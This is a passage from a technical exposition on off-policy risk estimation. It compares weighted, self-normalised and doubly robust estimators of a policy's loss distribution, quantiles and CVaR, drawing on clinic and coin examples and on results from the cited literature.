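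Egloff and Leippold (2010), in *Quantile Estimation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, drew the same distinction for simulations of credit losses. They compare the self-normalised, plain CDF and exceedance estimates, allowing a general divisor in each. They note that the resulting curves are "no longer genuine empirical distribution functions", since they may not start at zero or end at one. The plain CDF estimate always starts at zero, while the exceedance estimate always reaches one, so they call the exceedance estimate the proper choice for the right tail.

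### Self-normalising and its bias

With self-normalised weights, the estimated CDF starts at zero, never falls and ends at one, provided the log has at least one positive weight. The CDF and exceedance versions then add up to one, so there is only one estimate to report.

Dividing by the sum of the weights also removes any error that multiplies every weight by the same factor. If the clinic's software had recorded every action probability at half its true value, all the weights would double and the division would undo the mistake. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that simulation researchers use the method when they know a probability density only up to a constant, because the constant cancels.

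The price is bias. With a single record the weight cancels completely, and the estimated exceedance probability is 1 if the logged loss is above t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the logging policy's exceedance probability, not the target policy's. In longer logs the bias is approximately

G(t) × (E₀[w²] − w_t) / n,

where w_t is the average weight of the losses above t under the target policy. The formula comes from expanding 1/w̄ around one and keeping the terms of order 1/n. Self-normalising therefore understates the tail when the large losses follow actions that the logging policy avoided, since those records have large weights. It overstates the tail when the large losses follow actions that the logging policy favoured.

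The bias is usually small compared with the standard error. For the clinic whose logging policy gave injections to only 1% of patients, E₀[w²] is about 56. If the 1% of losses above t all follow injections, which have weight 75, then in a log of 10,000 patients the bias lowers the estimate by about 0.2% of the true value, while the standard error is more than 80% of that value.

### When self-normalising increases the noise

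Whether self-normalising also reduces the noise depends on where the large weights fall. Write Z for 1{L > t}. Applied to an exceedance probability, the variance formulas that Owen gives are, for large n,

n × Var = E₀[w² × Z] − G(t)² for the plain exceedance estimate,

n × Var ≈ E₀[w² × (Z − G(t))²] for the self-normalised estimate.

In the coin example, at a threshold that half the losses exceed, these are 0.75 without self-normalising and 0.50 with it, which is a clear gain. At a threshold that 1% exceed, they are 0.0199 and 0.0198. Dividing by w̄ is nearly the same as subtracting G(t) × (w̄ − 1), which is the control-variate correction with β equal to G(t). In the upper tail G(t) is small, so the correction hardly changes the estimate. In the earlier example of the experimental drug, the best β was 1.11, but self-normalising uses 0.01, so it hardly reduces the error.

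Self-normalising can also make the estimate worse. Let the logging policy choose each of two actions with probability 1/2, let the target policy choose them with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and suppose that the loss exceeds the budget always after the first action and never after the second. The true exceedance probability is ε. The weights are 2ε and 2(1 − ε), which gives

n × Var = ½ × 4ε² − ε² = ε² for the plain exceedance estimate,

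n × Var ≈ ½ × 4ε²(1 − ε)² + ½ × 4(1 − ε)²ε² = 4ε²(1 − ε)² for the self-normalised estimate.

For small ε, the self-normalised estimate has about four times the variance of the plain estimate. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 records, the standard errors are 0.0002 for the self-normalised estimate and 0.0001 for the plain one. Suppose a log has 5,050 records of the first action instead of 5,000. The plain estimate rises by 1%, from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The self-normalised estimate is close to ε times the ratio of the first action's count to the second's. The first count is 1% higher and the second is 1% lower, so the estimate rises by 2%, to 0.0102. An excess of large losses comes with a low average weight here, and dividing by that weight inflates an estimate that was already too high. The best β is slightly negative, so self-normalising corrects in the wrong direction.

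A different logging policy would not improve the self-normalised estimate, because Owen's formula for the sampling distribution that suits self-normalising best gives exactly the fair coin in this example. The plain estimate would have no error if the logging policy always took the first action, since every record would then have weight ε and a loss above the budget. Self-normalising the same log would give an exceedance probability of 1.

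More generally, Owen states that the self-normalised estimate needs overlap wherever the target policy may act, even where the quantity being averaged is zero. The plain exceedance estimate needs overlap only for actions that can produce a loss above t. This weaker requirement is of limited help to a clinic, which seldom knows beforehand that an unlogged treatment cannot produce such a loss.

Egloff and Leippold reach a similar conclusion about designing simulations. For the exceedance version, it is enough to keep the variance of the weighted tail events small, while the self-normalised version also requires a small variance of the weights. Bourigault and Bourigault keep n as the divisor in their tail certificate, which uses a bound for averages of independent terms. Dividing by the total weight would make the terms depend on one another.

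Huang and colleagues (2021) report results more favourable to self-normalising, but they compare it with the plain CDF estimate, not the exceedance estimate. They turned two classification datasets into logs by treating the features as contexts and the class labels as actions. A trained classifier served as the target policy. The logging policy followed it with probability 0.1 and otherwise chose a label at random. Over 500 runs, the self-normalised estimate's largest error across all thresholds was about the same as the plain CDF estimate's or smaller. This is to be expected, since the plain CDF estimate is at its worst near the top of the curve.

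### Quantiles that do not exist

The missing quantile in log B is a known problem in simulation. Whenever w̄ is below α, F̂ never reaches α, and the quantile is infinite by the usual convention. In the coin example, this happens to the 99% quantile in 46% of logs of 100 records, 16% of logs of 10,000 and fewer than one in a thousand logs of 100,000.

Reading the quantile from the exceedance curve avoids most of the trouble. This estimate, which Glynn studied in 1996, is the smallest t with Ĝ(t) ≤ 1 − α. It is never +∞, because Ĝ is zero at the largest recorded loss. Dong and Nakayama report that Glynn compared several weighted quantile estimates on a simple example, where the exceedance form could be the most accurate for levels near one and another form could be better for levels near zero.

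The exceedance form still fails if w̄ is at most 1 − α, because every threshold then qualifies and the smallest is minus infinity, or zero for losses that cannot be negative. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (Bettels and Weber, 2025) uses Glynn's form to estimate risk measures for computationally demanding simulation models, and assumes samples large enough for the quantile to be finite. Drawing more samples can help meet that assumption in a simulation, but the sample size of a finished log is fixed.

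If the logging policy rarely took the action that the target policy always takes, a log may contain no matching record. Every weight is then zero, so the CDF-based quantile is infinite, the self-normalised estimate is zero divided by zero, and the exceedance-based quantile is zero. The last result is the most dangerous because it looks like a valid answer.

An estimated quantile can also exist but fail to converge. Egloff and Leippold prove that all three of their quantile estimates converge when the distribution function is strictly increasing at the quantile. Policy B, whose loss is 0 for 99% of patients and 1000 for the rest, does not meet this condition at the 99% level, because F is exactly 0.99 at every loss from 0 to just below 1000. If Ĝ(0) is at or below 0.01, the estimated quantile is 0, and if it is slightly above, the estimate is 1000. The estimate keeps switching between these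 two values however long the log becomes.

Their remedy for the exceedance version is to divide by more than n. This lowers every estimated exceedance probability and makes the quantile settle at the lower value, which is 0 here. The adjustment is negligible in very large samples but not in ordinary ones. For policy B logged by a fair coin, with 10,000 records, the smallest divisor their condition allows is about 12,600. That would cut every estimated exceedance probability by about a fifth, which stabilizes the quantile but greatly understates the risk. The 99% CVaR needs no such adjustment, because a small error in Ĝ(0) moves it only slightly away from 1000.

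## Adding a model of the outcomes

Each repair so far makes the same assumption for every patient about the probability that the weights leave unassigned. Placing this missing mass at D treats it as the worst possible loss, and the exceedance estimate treats it as no loss. An outcome model instead predicts losses for each patient. For a context x and an action a, it gives a distribution function M(t | x, a), the predicted probability that the loss is at most t. An analyst can build the model from expert studies or a simulator, or fit it to the log.

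### The model on its own

The model-only estimate averages the predictions over the logged contexts, using the target policy's action probabilities:

F̂_M(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(t | xᵢ, π), where M(t | x, π) = Σₐ π(a | x) × M(t | x, a).

The estimate from the outcome model alone uses no importance weights, so its variance is low. Its bias at a loss threshold t is the model's average error at t under the target policy, and a longer log does not remove this bias if the model has the wrong form.

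The relative error is usually worst in the upper tail, where the model has the least data. Suppose the logging policy gave injections to 1% of patients and 1% of injections lead to a loss above t. A log of 10,000 patients then has about 100 injection records, and with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, none of them shows such a loss. In that case the model has to extrapolate from ordinary losses, so its tail depends on the shape the analyst chose. If the true losses are exponential with mean 100, 1% of them exceed 460. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation puts only 0.016% above 460, about a sixtieth of the true share, and gives a 99% CVaR of 367 when the truth is 561. At a loss of 100, the same model predicts an exceedance probability of 50% when the truth is 37%, an error that is larger in absolute terms but much less serious.

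Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On one dataset, the model-only estimate looked competitive when they measured the largest error in the estimated distribution function, but its estimates of risk measures were relatively poor.

### Correcting the model with the log

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction from each recorded loss:

F̂_DR(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ { M(t | xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × [1{Lᵢ ≤ t} − M(t | xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

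The first term is the prediction for patient i under the target policy. The bracket is the difference between the patient's outcome and the prediction for the treatment the patient received. The weight scales this difference, as it did the plain counts.

With correct weights, the estimate is unbiased for any model M. By the same cancellation as before, w × M(t | x, a) has the same average under the logging policy as M(t | x, π), so the two model terms cancel on average. The remaining term, w × 1{L ≤ t}, has average F(t).

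This argument requires that the model was not fitted to the losses it is compared with. A flexible model that memorised each patient's loss would make every bracket zero, leaving the model-only estimate. The usual solution is cross-fitting, which means splitting the log, fitting the model on one part, computing the corrections on the other, then swapping the parts and averaging. *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) does this for randomised experiments, with a separate machine-learning fit at each threshold, and shows that small errors in the fitted curves have no first-order effect on the estimate.

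The earlier estimates are special cases. If the model predicts the same curve M(t) for every patient and action, the formula reduces to

F̂_DR(t) = F̂(t) + (1 − w̄) × M(t).

The model then determines only where to add missing mass or remove excess mass. The table shows the results of applying four such models to logs A and B from the previous section, where D is 100.

| Prediction for every patient | Resulting estimate | 90% CVaR, log A | 90% CVaR, log B |
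|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of D | CDF clipped at one, missing mass at D | 10 | 100 |
| Loss of 0 | Exceedance, capped at one | 50 | 50 |
| The self-normalised distribution | Self-normalised | 50 | 50 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | A new estimate | 18 to 50, depending on the repair | 75 |

The self-normalised row uses a model fitted to the same records that it corrects, which is where its bias comes from.

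### How much a model helps in the tail

Write F(t | x, a) for the true distribution function of the loss given the context and action. Huang and colleagues show that

n × Var F̂_DR(t) = E₀[w² × F(t | x, a) × (1 − F(t | x, a))] + Var[F(t | x, π)] + E[Var₀(w × (F(t | x, a) − M(t | x, a)) | x)],

where Var₀ is the variance over the logging policy's choice of action. The first two parts, from the randomness of the loss and the mix of patients, are the same as for the weighted CDF estimate. The model affects only the third part, which depends on the model's error instead of on F itself.

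In the coin example, the third part of the variance was 0.9801 for the CDF estimate at a threshold that 1% of losses exceed. A perfect model removes this part. For the exceedance estimate, though, it is 0.0001 of a total of 0.0199, so even a perfect model reduces the variance by only half a percent. The rest comes from which patients happen to suffer the large losses, and no model can predict that if all patients are alike.

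A model improves the tail estimate more when it can identify the patients at risk. Suppose that 2% of patients are recorded as frail, that half of them have a loss above t, and that nobody else does. The overall exceedance probability is still 1%, but a perfect model reduces the variance from 0.0199 to 0.0149, as much as a third more records would. The experimental drug that the learned policy gives to 1% of patients is a more extreme case, since everyone on it, and nobody else, has a loss above t. A model that predicts a 90% chance of such a loss for drug patients, and none for the others, reduces the standard error from 0.0032 to 0.0003. The log of 10,000 records contains only about ten drug patients, so a model this good would probably have to be fitted to other data, such as an earlier trial.

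A bad model can also increase the variance. When all patients are alike, the doubly robust estimate has lower variance than the exceedance estimate only if the predicted exceedance probability lies between zero and twice the true probability.

### Two chances to be right

When the clinic has to estimate the logging probabilities, the weights may be wrong too. Huang and colleagues show that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the log grows, in two cases: if the estimated logging probabilities converge to the true ones, or if the model does. This is the source of the name "doubly robust". The bias is the average, under the target policy, of

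(1 − π₀ / π̂₀) × (M − F),

where π̂₀ is the estimated logging probability. The product is zero if either factor is zero.

Suppose that the target policy gives everyone the injection, that 4% of injections lead to a loss above t, and that the model predicts 3%. As in the earlier example, the clinic uses a logging probability of 0.2 when the true one was 0.1, which halves every weight. On average, the exceedance estimate is then 2%, the model-only estimate 3% and the doubly robust estimate 3.5%. If the clinic instead uses 0.02, the weights are five times too large, and the exceedance estimate averages 20% and the doubly robust estimate 8%. The doubly robust estimate can therefore be less accurate than the model alone when both the model and the logging probabilities are wrong.

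If the software records its own randomisation, the first case holds automatically and the outcome model affects only the variance. If it does not, the logging policy has to be estimated, which Huang and colleagues say is often much easier than modelling the outcomes.

For contexts in which the logging policy never takes the target policy's action, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* uses the model's prediction with no correction. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 patients had such a context, and placing their share at D filled half of the worst 10%. The model would instead spread that share along its predicted curve, which may be far more realistic but can't be checked against the log. The paper's error bound includes the model's error on those contexts rather than their whole share. The paper also warns that the doubly robust estimate may do worse than weighting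 if the model is badly wrong.

### A curve that can fall

At t = D no recorded loss exceeds the threshold, and a proper model curve equals one. Every bracket is zero and every first term is one, so the doubly robust estimate equals one in every log, whatever the weights. The exceedance version of the estimate is one minus the CDF version, so there is no longer a choice between two estimates of the tail.

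The defects now lie in the middle of the curve. Take a log with a single record, with weight 2 and a loss of 60, and suppose that the target policy always takes the logged action and that the model predicts losses uniform on 0 to 100. Then

F̂_DR(t) = t/100 + 2 × (1{60 ≤ t} − t/100) = 2 × 1{60 ≤ t} − t/100.

The curve starts at 0, falls to −0.6 just below a loss of 60, jumps to 1.4 at 60, and falls back to 1.0 at 100. A single record produces a negative probability, a probability above one, and a distribution function that decreases. This happens because, between recorded losses, each record adds the model's predicted curve once and subtracts it w times, so a record with a weight w above one pulls the curve down.

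Clipping this curve to the range from 0 to 1 leaves a single step at 60, which is a proper distribution function but retains nothing of the model. Clipping is generally not enough for larger logs. In log A, with the uniform model, the curve is F̂(t) − 0.2 × t/100. It reaches 0.98 at a loss of 10, falls to 0.90 just below 50, jumps to 1.10 at 50, and falls to 1.0 at 100. After clipping, it still falls between 10 and 50, so it is not a distribution function.

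In log B the average weight is below one, so the model's curve is added instead of subtracted and the estimate never falls. The estimated 90% CVaR is 75, because the uniform model puts half of the missing 0.2 between 50 and 100. Huang and colleagues fit a separate model at each threshold, which can make the estimate fall in more places because the fitted values need not rise with the threshold.

### Repairing the fall

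Huang and colleagues replace the value at each threshold with the highest value reached so far, and then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1:

F̂_max(t) = min{1, max{0, max over s ≤ t of F̂_DR(s)}}.

This running maximum can only raise the distribution function, and a higher distribution function means lower quantiles and a lower CVaR. That is the unsafe direction for losses. Huang and colleagues work with rewards, where it is the cautious direction because it makes low rewards look more likely. Converting rewards to losses reverses the axis, so the running maximum becomes a running minimum taken from the right, with each threshold receiving the lowest value at or beyond it. Applying the original formula to losses without this conversion gives the optimistic version.

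Isotonic regression is a compromise between the two. It finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the estimate in squared error, by replacing neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average until the whole curve is in order. Ham, Westling and Doss (2024), in *Doubly robust estimation and inference for a log-concave counterfactual density*, clip the curve first, apply isotonic regression on a fine grid and hold the curve constant between grid points. Their suggested grid ends at the largest recorded outcome. For losses, a grid that ends at D is better, since the model may put probability beyond the largest loss in the log. Their last step fits a log-concave density, which has one peak and a light tail, and so would exclude the rare disasters that matter here.

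To rearrange a curve, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, evaluate it on a fine, evenly spaced grid and sort the values in increasing order. For a distribution function, the grid would run over the losses from 0 to D.

The table shows the four repairs of log A's clipped curve.

| Repair | Curve between losses of 10 and 50 | 95% quantile | 90% CVaR |
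|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 0.98 | 10 | 18 |
| Rearrangement | rises from 0.90 to 0.98 | 35 | 34 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.94 | 50 | 34 |
| Running minimum from the right | 0.90 | 50 | 50 |

This ordering of the CVaRs holds in general. Rearrangement moves values along the loss axis without changing them, so it leaves unchanged any risk measure that is an area or a length under the clipped exceedance curve, including CVaR and the quantile. Isotonic regression averages the exceedance probabilities before CVaR caps them at 1 − α, which can raise the CVaR but never lower it. Both repaired curves lie between the running minimum and the running maximum. *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression* (Westling, van der Laan and Carone, 2018) also mentions a proposal by Daouia and Park to average the running minimum and maximum, which gives 34 here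 as well.

None of the four repairs can increase the largest error. If the estimate is within ε of the truth at every threshold, so is the running maximum, because an earlier high point exceeds the truth at its own threshold by at most ε, and the truth never decreases as the threshold rises. A similar argument covers the running minimum. Westling and colleagues prove the result for isotonic regression on its grid, and *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2008) shows that rearrangement brings a curve closer to a monotone target. But the largest error on the whole curve can easily exceed 0.01, so these guarantees do not ensure an accurate estimate of a 1% tail.

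Westling and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 records, and estimated a doubly robust distribution function from each. In some datasets, the largest error was more than 25% higher before isotonic regression than after it. The difference between the raw and repaired curves shrank faster than 1/√n, as their theory predicts when the true curve rises steadily. They evaluated the curve only at outcomes between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the results don't cover the extremes.

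Chernozhukov and colleagues consider isotonic regression best for targets that are nearly flat, and rearrangement best for steep ones. This favours isotonic regression in the upper tail of a distribution function, which is nearly flat, and rearrangement for estimating high quantiles directly, because the quantile function is steep there. However, *Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) notes that isotonic regression tends to produce flat stretches, which bias the estimate in finite samples if the true curve rises throughout. In log A, the 95% quantile jumps across such a stretch to 50. When underestimating the quantile is the worse error, the running minimum is the safest of the four methods.

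The outcome distribution can also be estimated without thresholds. *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) represents the whole distribution by its average in a space of smooth functions, called a kernel mean embedding, and applies the doubly robust correction to that average. The result can be used to test whether two policies' outcome distributions differ and to draw samples from the estimated distribution. This approach is less direct for questions about a budget, which concern one exact threshold. An analyst who needs only one quantile or CVaR can instead correct that quantity directly.

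### Tests on classification data and a diabetes simulator

Huang and colleagues used two classification datasets, PageBlocks (5,472 records, 10 features and 5 labels) and OptDigits (5,620 records, 64 features and 10 labels). The logging policy described earlier followed the target policy 10% of the time and chose at random otherwise, so no weight could exceed 3.6 on PageBlocks or 5.3 on OptDigits. The reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. For the outcome model, they fitted a logistic regression for each action and threshold on one half of the data and computed the estimate on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results.

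On PageBlocks, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimate had the lowest error at every sample size. It needed about a tenth of the data that the weighted and self-normalised estimates needed to reach the same error. On OptDigits the model fitted poorly in small samples, and the doubly robust estimate was worse than the other two. As the data grew, the model improved and the doubly robust estimate became better than both. The estimates of the mean, the variance and the 50% CVaR on OptDigits followed the same pattern, and the doubly robust estimate had lower variance above about 1,000 records.

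The advantage on PageBlocks depends on the measure. The conference version of the paper also reports squared errors for the mean reward, which were 0.0044 for the weighted estimate and 0.0016 for the doubly robust one at 100 records, and 0.000071 and 0.000034 at 5,472 records. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of records, so by this measure the doubly robust estimate needs two to three times fewer records, rather than ten times fewer.

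In a further experiment on PageBlocks, the doubly robust estimate had the lowest error at every share of the target policy tested in the logging mixture. Its advantage was clearest when that share was small and the weights were large. In another experiment, on nine datasets with a share of one half, it generally matched or beat the other estimates, but it sometimes did slightly worse in small samples when the model was hard to specify.

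None of these experiments tests how well a method estimates a tail. The reward is 0 or 1, so the distribution function has one unknown value, the probability of a wrong label, which determines every risk measure. The estimated distribution function can hardly decrease in this setting, so the experiments also do not compare ways of correcting one that does.

The conference version adds a harder test, a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which a controller sets insulin doses over a day. The reward depends on how often blood glucose stays within acceptable limits. The target policy was the simulator's built-in controller, and Huang and colleagues estimated its reward distribution function, its mean reward and the average of its worst 5% of rewards. Over 100 repetitions, the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than the weighted, self-normalised and model-only estimates. Low rewards correspond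 to high losses, so the weighted CDF estimate in this test corresponds to the exceedance estimate for losses, a demanding comparison for the tail. A day of dosing involves many decisions, and a follow-up paper, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment for Markov Decision Processes*, develops a doubly robust estimate for that setting.

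## From the estimated distribution to quantiles and CVaR

Once the estimated curve is repaired, the quantile and CVaR follow by arithmetic. Statisticians call this the plug-in step, because the estimate takes the place of the unknown distribution in the definitions. With Ĝ for the estimated exceedance probability,

estimated Q(α) = the smallest t with Ĝ(t) ≤ 1 − α,

estimated CVaR(α) = ∫₀ᴰ min{Ĝ(t) / (1 − α), 1} dt.

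Summing over the sorted losses gives the same CVaR as the integral. The calculation starts from the largest loss and adds up the records' probabilities, which are wᵢ/n for the exceedance estimate, until the total reaches 1 − α. The last record's full probability would usually take the total past 1 − α, so only the part needed to reach 1 − α counts. CVaR is the sum of each loss times its counted probability, divided by 1 − α.

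### Six losses and four answers

After self-normalising, log A gives six equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 50. At a level of 0.7, the quantile is 10, because the distribution function is 0.667 at a loss of 4 and 0.833 at a loss of 10. The tail has a probability of 0.3, of which the loss of 50 accounts for 0.167 and the loss of 10 for the other 0.133. CVaR is therefore (0.167 × 50 + 0.133 × 10) / 0.3 = 32.2.

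| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the losses at or above the quantile | 30 |
| Average of the losses strictly above the quantile | 50 |
| Losses at or above the quantile, each times its probability, summed and divided by 0.3 | 33.3 |
| CVaR | 32.2 |

The 33.3 is too high because the shortcut adds up losses over 0.333 of probability but divides by 0.3. The error equals the surplus probability times the quantile, divided by 1 − α, and it can be much larger than it is here. Under policy A every patient has a loss of 10, so the 95% CVaR is 10, but the shortcut gives 10 / 0.05 = 200.

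Chandak and colleagues define their CVaR estimate this way, for the lower tail of rewards. If the six losses are turned into rewards by subtracting them from 100, their formula gives an average of 77.8 for the worst 30% of rewards, which corresponds to a loss of 22.2. The error now makes the policy look safer. If the losses are subtracted from 1000 instead, the formula gives 1078, which is more than the largest possible reward. In a long log where all losses differ, the surplus is at most one record's probability. For the clinic with 10,000 patients and weights of up to 3.75, the error at the 99% level is then at most 3.75% of the quantile. When many patients share the same loss, such as a standard fee, the error does not shrink as the log grows.

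### Both quantities from one minimisation

Replacing the expectation in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a weighted average over the log gives

Ĥ(q) = q + Σᵢ wᵢ (Lᵢ − q)₊ / (n(1 − α)),

and the estimated CVaR is the smallest value of Ĥ(q) for q between 0 and D. Pariente and Indelman use the same estimate with weights that add up to one.

This is the plug-in estimate in another form. The excess (L − q)₊ is the length of the stretch of thresholds between q and L, so the weighted average excess is the area under Ĝ to the right of q:

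Ĥ(q) = q + (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫_q^D Ĝ(t) dt.

*Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) writes the population formula in the same form. The slope of Ĥ is 1 − Ĝ(q) / (1 − α), so, as with the clinic's reserve, raising q lowers Ĥ only while Ĝ(q) is above 1 − α. The smallest minimiser is therefore the exceedance quantile, the smallest q with Ĝ(q) ≤ 1 − α.

At that point Ĥ equals the capped integral, because the cap of one applies exactly to the thresholds below the quantile. For the six losses, Ĥ(10) = 10 + (40 / 6) / 0.3 = 32.2. The restriction to q ≥ 0 matters only if the average weight is below 1 − α, because Ĥ would then keep falling as q went below zero.

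### The estimated CVaR is too low on average

With unnormalised weights, Ĥ(q) is unbiased for every fixed q, since the weighted average of (L − q)₊ is unbiased. Write H(q) for its expected value. For any q, the minimum of Ĥ is at most Ĥ(q), and taking averages over logs gives

E[min over q of Ĥ(q)] ≤ H(q).

Setting q to the true quantile makes the right-hand side the true CVaR, so the estimate is too low on average, at every sample size and for every loss distribution. This bias arises because q is fitted to the particular log, including its random variation.

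The bias is usually small. When the loss has a density f, it is approximately

−Var Ĝ(Q) / (2 (1 − α) f(Q)),

which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Suppose that the losses are exponential with mean 100 and that the log comes from the fair coin of the earlier example, with 10,000 records. The true 99% CVaR is 561, and the estimate is about 1 too low on average.

Rare disasters make the bias much worse. Policy B has a loss of 1000 with probability exactly 0.01, so its true 99% CVaR is 1000. The estimate is 1000 in about half of all such logs and lower in the rest, and it averages about 944. For the policy with a 1 in 1000 chance of a loss of 1000, the true 99.9% CVaR is also 1000. A fair-coin log of 500 records contains a matching disaster with probability 22%. The estimate is 1000 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 221.

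Splitting the log reverses the bias. If one half chooses q and the other supplies the average excess, the estimate is unbiased for H(q) at the chosen q. Any threshold other than the true quantile gives an equal or larger value of H, a property that *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) also relies on. The split estimate is therefore too high on average, or unbiased if H is flat. For the 1 in 1000 disaster H is flat, so the split estimate averages exactly 1000. But removing the bias makes the estimate less useful here, because it is 0 in 78% of logs and at least 8000, eight times the largest possible loss, in another 10%.

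The proof fails for self-normalised weights because dividing by the total weight biases the average excess. For example, with a single matching record, the self-normalised CVaR is that record's loss at every level. If both policies can take the same actions, the average of this estimate is the logging policy's mean loss, which may be above or below the target policy's CVaR.

### Where a small error in probability matters

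Suppose a loss of 100 occurs with probability 0.0501, and otherwise there is no loss. The 95% quantile is 100, because the probability of a loss is more than 0.05. If the probability is 0.0499 instead, the quantile is 0. CVaR is 100 in the first case and 100 × 0.0499 / 0.05 = 99.8 in the second.

No realistic log can distinguish these two cases. A fair-coin log needs about 2.4 million records to bring the standard error of the exceedance estimate down to 0.0002, the difference between the two probabilities. As with policy B, the estimated quantile will switch between its two possible values from log to log, while the estimated CVaR will be close to 100 either way. In general, an error of at most ε in the exceedance curve can change CVaR by at most εD / (1 − α), but no such limit holds for the quantile.

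CVaR does remain sensitive to the size of the largest losses, so a single mistyped bill could distort it.

### How the errors grow far out in the tail

The large-sample variance of the quantile follows from the slope of the curve. Near the quantile Q, the exceedance curve falls by f(Q) for each unit of loss. If Ĝ is too high by e, it crosses 1 − α too late by e / f(Q). Dividing the variance of Ĝ(Q) by f(Q)² gives

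n × Var(estimated quantile) ≈ {E₀[w² × 1{L > Q}] − (1 − α)²} / f(Q)².

Bettels and Weber state this formula and credit it to Glynn's 1996 paper and to Ahn and Shyamalkumar, who later proved it under weaker conditions. The formula requires a positive density at the quantile, which the last example lacks.

For CVaR, an error in q hardly matters, because Ĥ is almost flat near its minimum. What remains is the error in the average excess at the true quantile:

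n × Var(estimated CVaR) ≈ {E₀[w² × (L − Q)₊²] − (E₀[w × (L − Q)₊])²} / (1 − α)².

Hult and Svensson get an equivalent result by summing the errors of Ĝ, including their covariances, over all thresholds beyond the quantile. The density cancels in that sum. The formula contains the squared excess loss, so the largest losses dominate it, especially if they have large weights.

The two variances depend differently on the shape of the tail. The table applies the formulas to a fair-coin log of 10,000 records, in which about 50 matching records lie beyond the 99% quantile. In a power-law tail with exponent a, the probability of a loss exceeding t is proportional to t⁻ᵃ, so when a = 3, doubling t cuts that probability to an eighth.

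| Loss distribution | Standard error of the 99% quantile, as a share of its value | Standard error of the 99% CVaR, as a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3% | 4% |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 5% | 9% |
| Power law, exponent 2.1 | 7% | 32% |

When the tail exponent is 2 or less, the CVaR estimate has infinite variance, although the quantile can still be estimated well. A known maximum loss D keeps the variance finite, but the error can still be large if D is large.

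Moving from the 99% to the 99.9% level leaves about five matching records beyond the quantile and raises the power-law errors by a factor of about 3.2. He, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* that ordinary simulation needs a sample size of roughly one over the tail probability to give meaningful information. That is about 1000 samples at the 99.9% level, and twice as many in a fair-coin log.

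The quantile's variance is difficult to estimate from the log because it depends on the density at the quantile. Kallus, Mao and Uehara (2019), in *Localized Debiased Machine Learning*, suggest a weighted kernel estimate, which counts the records close to the estimated quantile. They recommend self-normalising it because it may be unstable, and in the tail there may be only a few records to count. Newer estimators still need the density. For example, the influence function in *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026), which gives each record's contribution to the error, divides by it.

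Estimating the variance of the CVaR estimate doesn't require a density, only the sample variance of the weighted excesses. But if the estimated quantile is the largest recorded loss, as at the 90% level in logs A and B, every excess is zero, so the estimated variance is also zero even though the CVaR estimate is at its least reliable.

### Estimating one quantile directly

An analyst who needs only one quantile does not have to estimate the whole distribution. Economists have studied this problem through the quantile treatment effect, which is the difference between a quantile of the outcome under a policy that treats everyone and the same quantile under a policy that treats no one. Firpo gave the first efficient estimator in 2007. According to Kallus and colleagues, it weights the records by estimated treatment probabilities and has the smallest possible large-sample variance under strong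 smoothness conditions. They warn that with other ways of estimating the probabilities, errors in the probabilities can make the quantile estimate converge more slowly.

A weighted quantile can also come from minimising

Σᵢ wᵢ × ρ(Lᵢ − q), with ρ(u) = αu for u ≥ 0 and (1 − α)|u| for u < 0.

The slope of this sum is zero where the records below q hold a share α of the total weight, so its minimiser is the self-normalised quantile. The weighted Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the exceedance quantile instead. When the weights average one, the two objectives differ only by terms that do not depend on q, so they give the same quantile. Otherwise, they can give different quantiles.

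The doubly robust version looks for the q at which F̂_DR(q) = α. It needs the outcome model's prediction at every candidate q, and because F̂_DR can fall, it may cross α more than once. Kallus and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting the model at only one threshold. They proceed in three steps:

1. Compute a rough quantile q₀ by weighting alone, on one part of the log.
2. On another part, fit a model of the probability that the loss is at most q₀, which is an ordinary yes-or-no prediction problem.
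3. On the remaining part, solve the doubly robust equation for q while keeping the model's predictions fixed at q₀.

The parts then swap roles so that the last step uses every record. Since the predictions no longer change with q, the model adds the same constant to the weighted distribution function at every q. The resulting function therefore never decreases, and the estimate is the quantile of the weighted distribution function at a slightly adjusted level. If the model predicts α for everyone, the estimate is exactly the self-normalised quantile.

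This shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy in large samples, provided that the rough quantile and the fitted models converge fast enough. Kallus and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 20 patient characteristics and between 100 and 25,600 records, using random forests for the predictions. When estimating the two-thirds quantile, it had clearly lower error than weighting alone and than two methods that model the whole distribution, and it was the only one whose confidence intervals had good coverage.

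They also estimated how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects a household's financial assets. Because eligibility was not randomly assigned, they adjusted for income, age and other characteristics. This reduced the difference between the medians from $8,978 to between $4,157 and $5,135, depending on the prediction method and the number of splits. The standard errors were seven to nine times larger at the 75% quantile than at the 25% quantile. The variance formula gives this pattern when data are sparser at the upper quantile, as they typically are for wealth. Data are usually even sparser in the upper tail of a loss distribution.

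### Generating the missing outcomes

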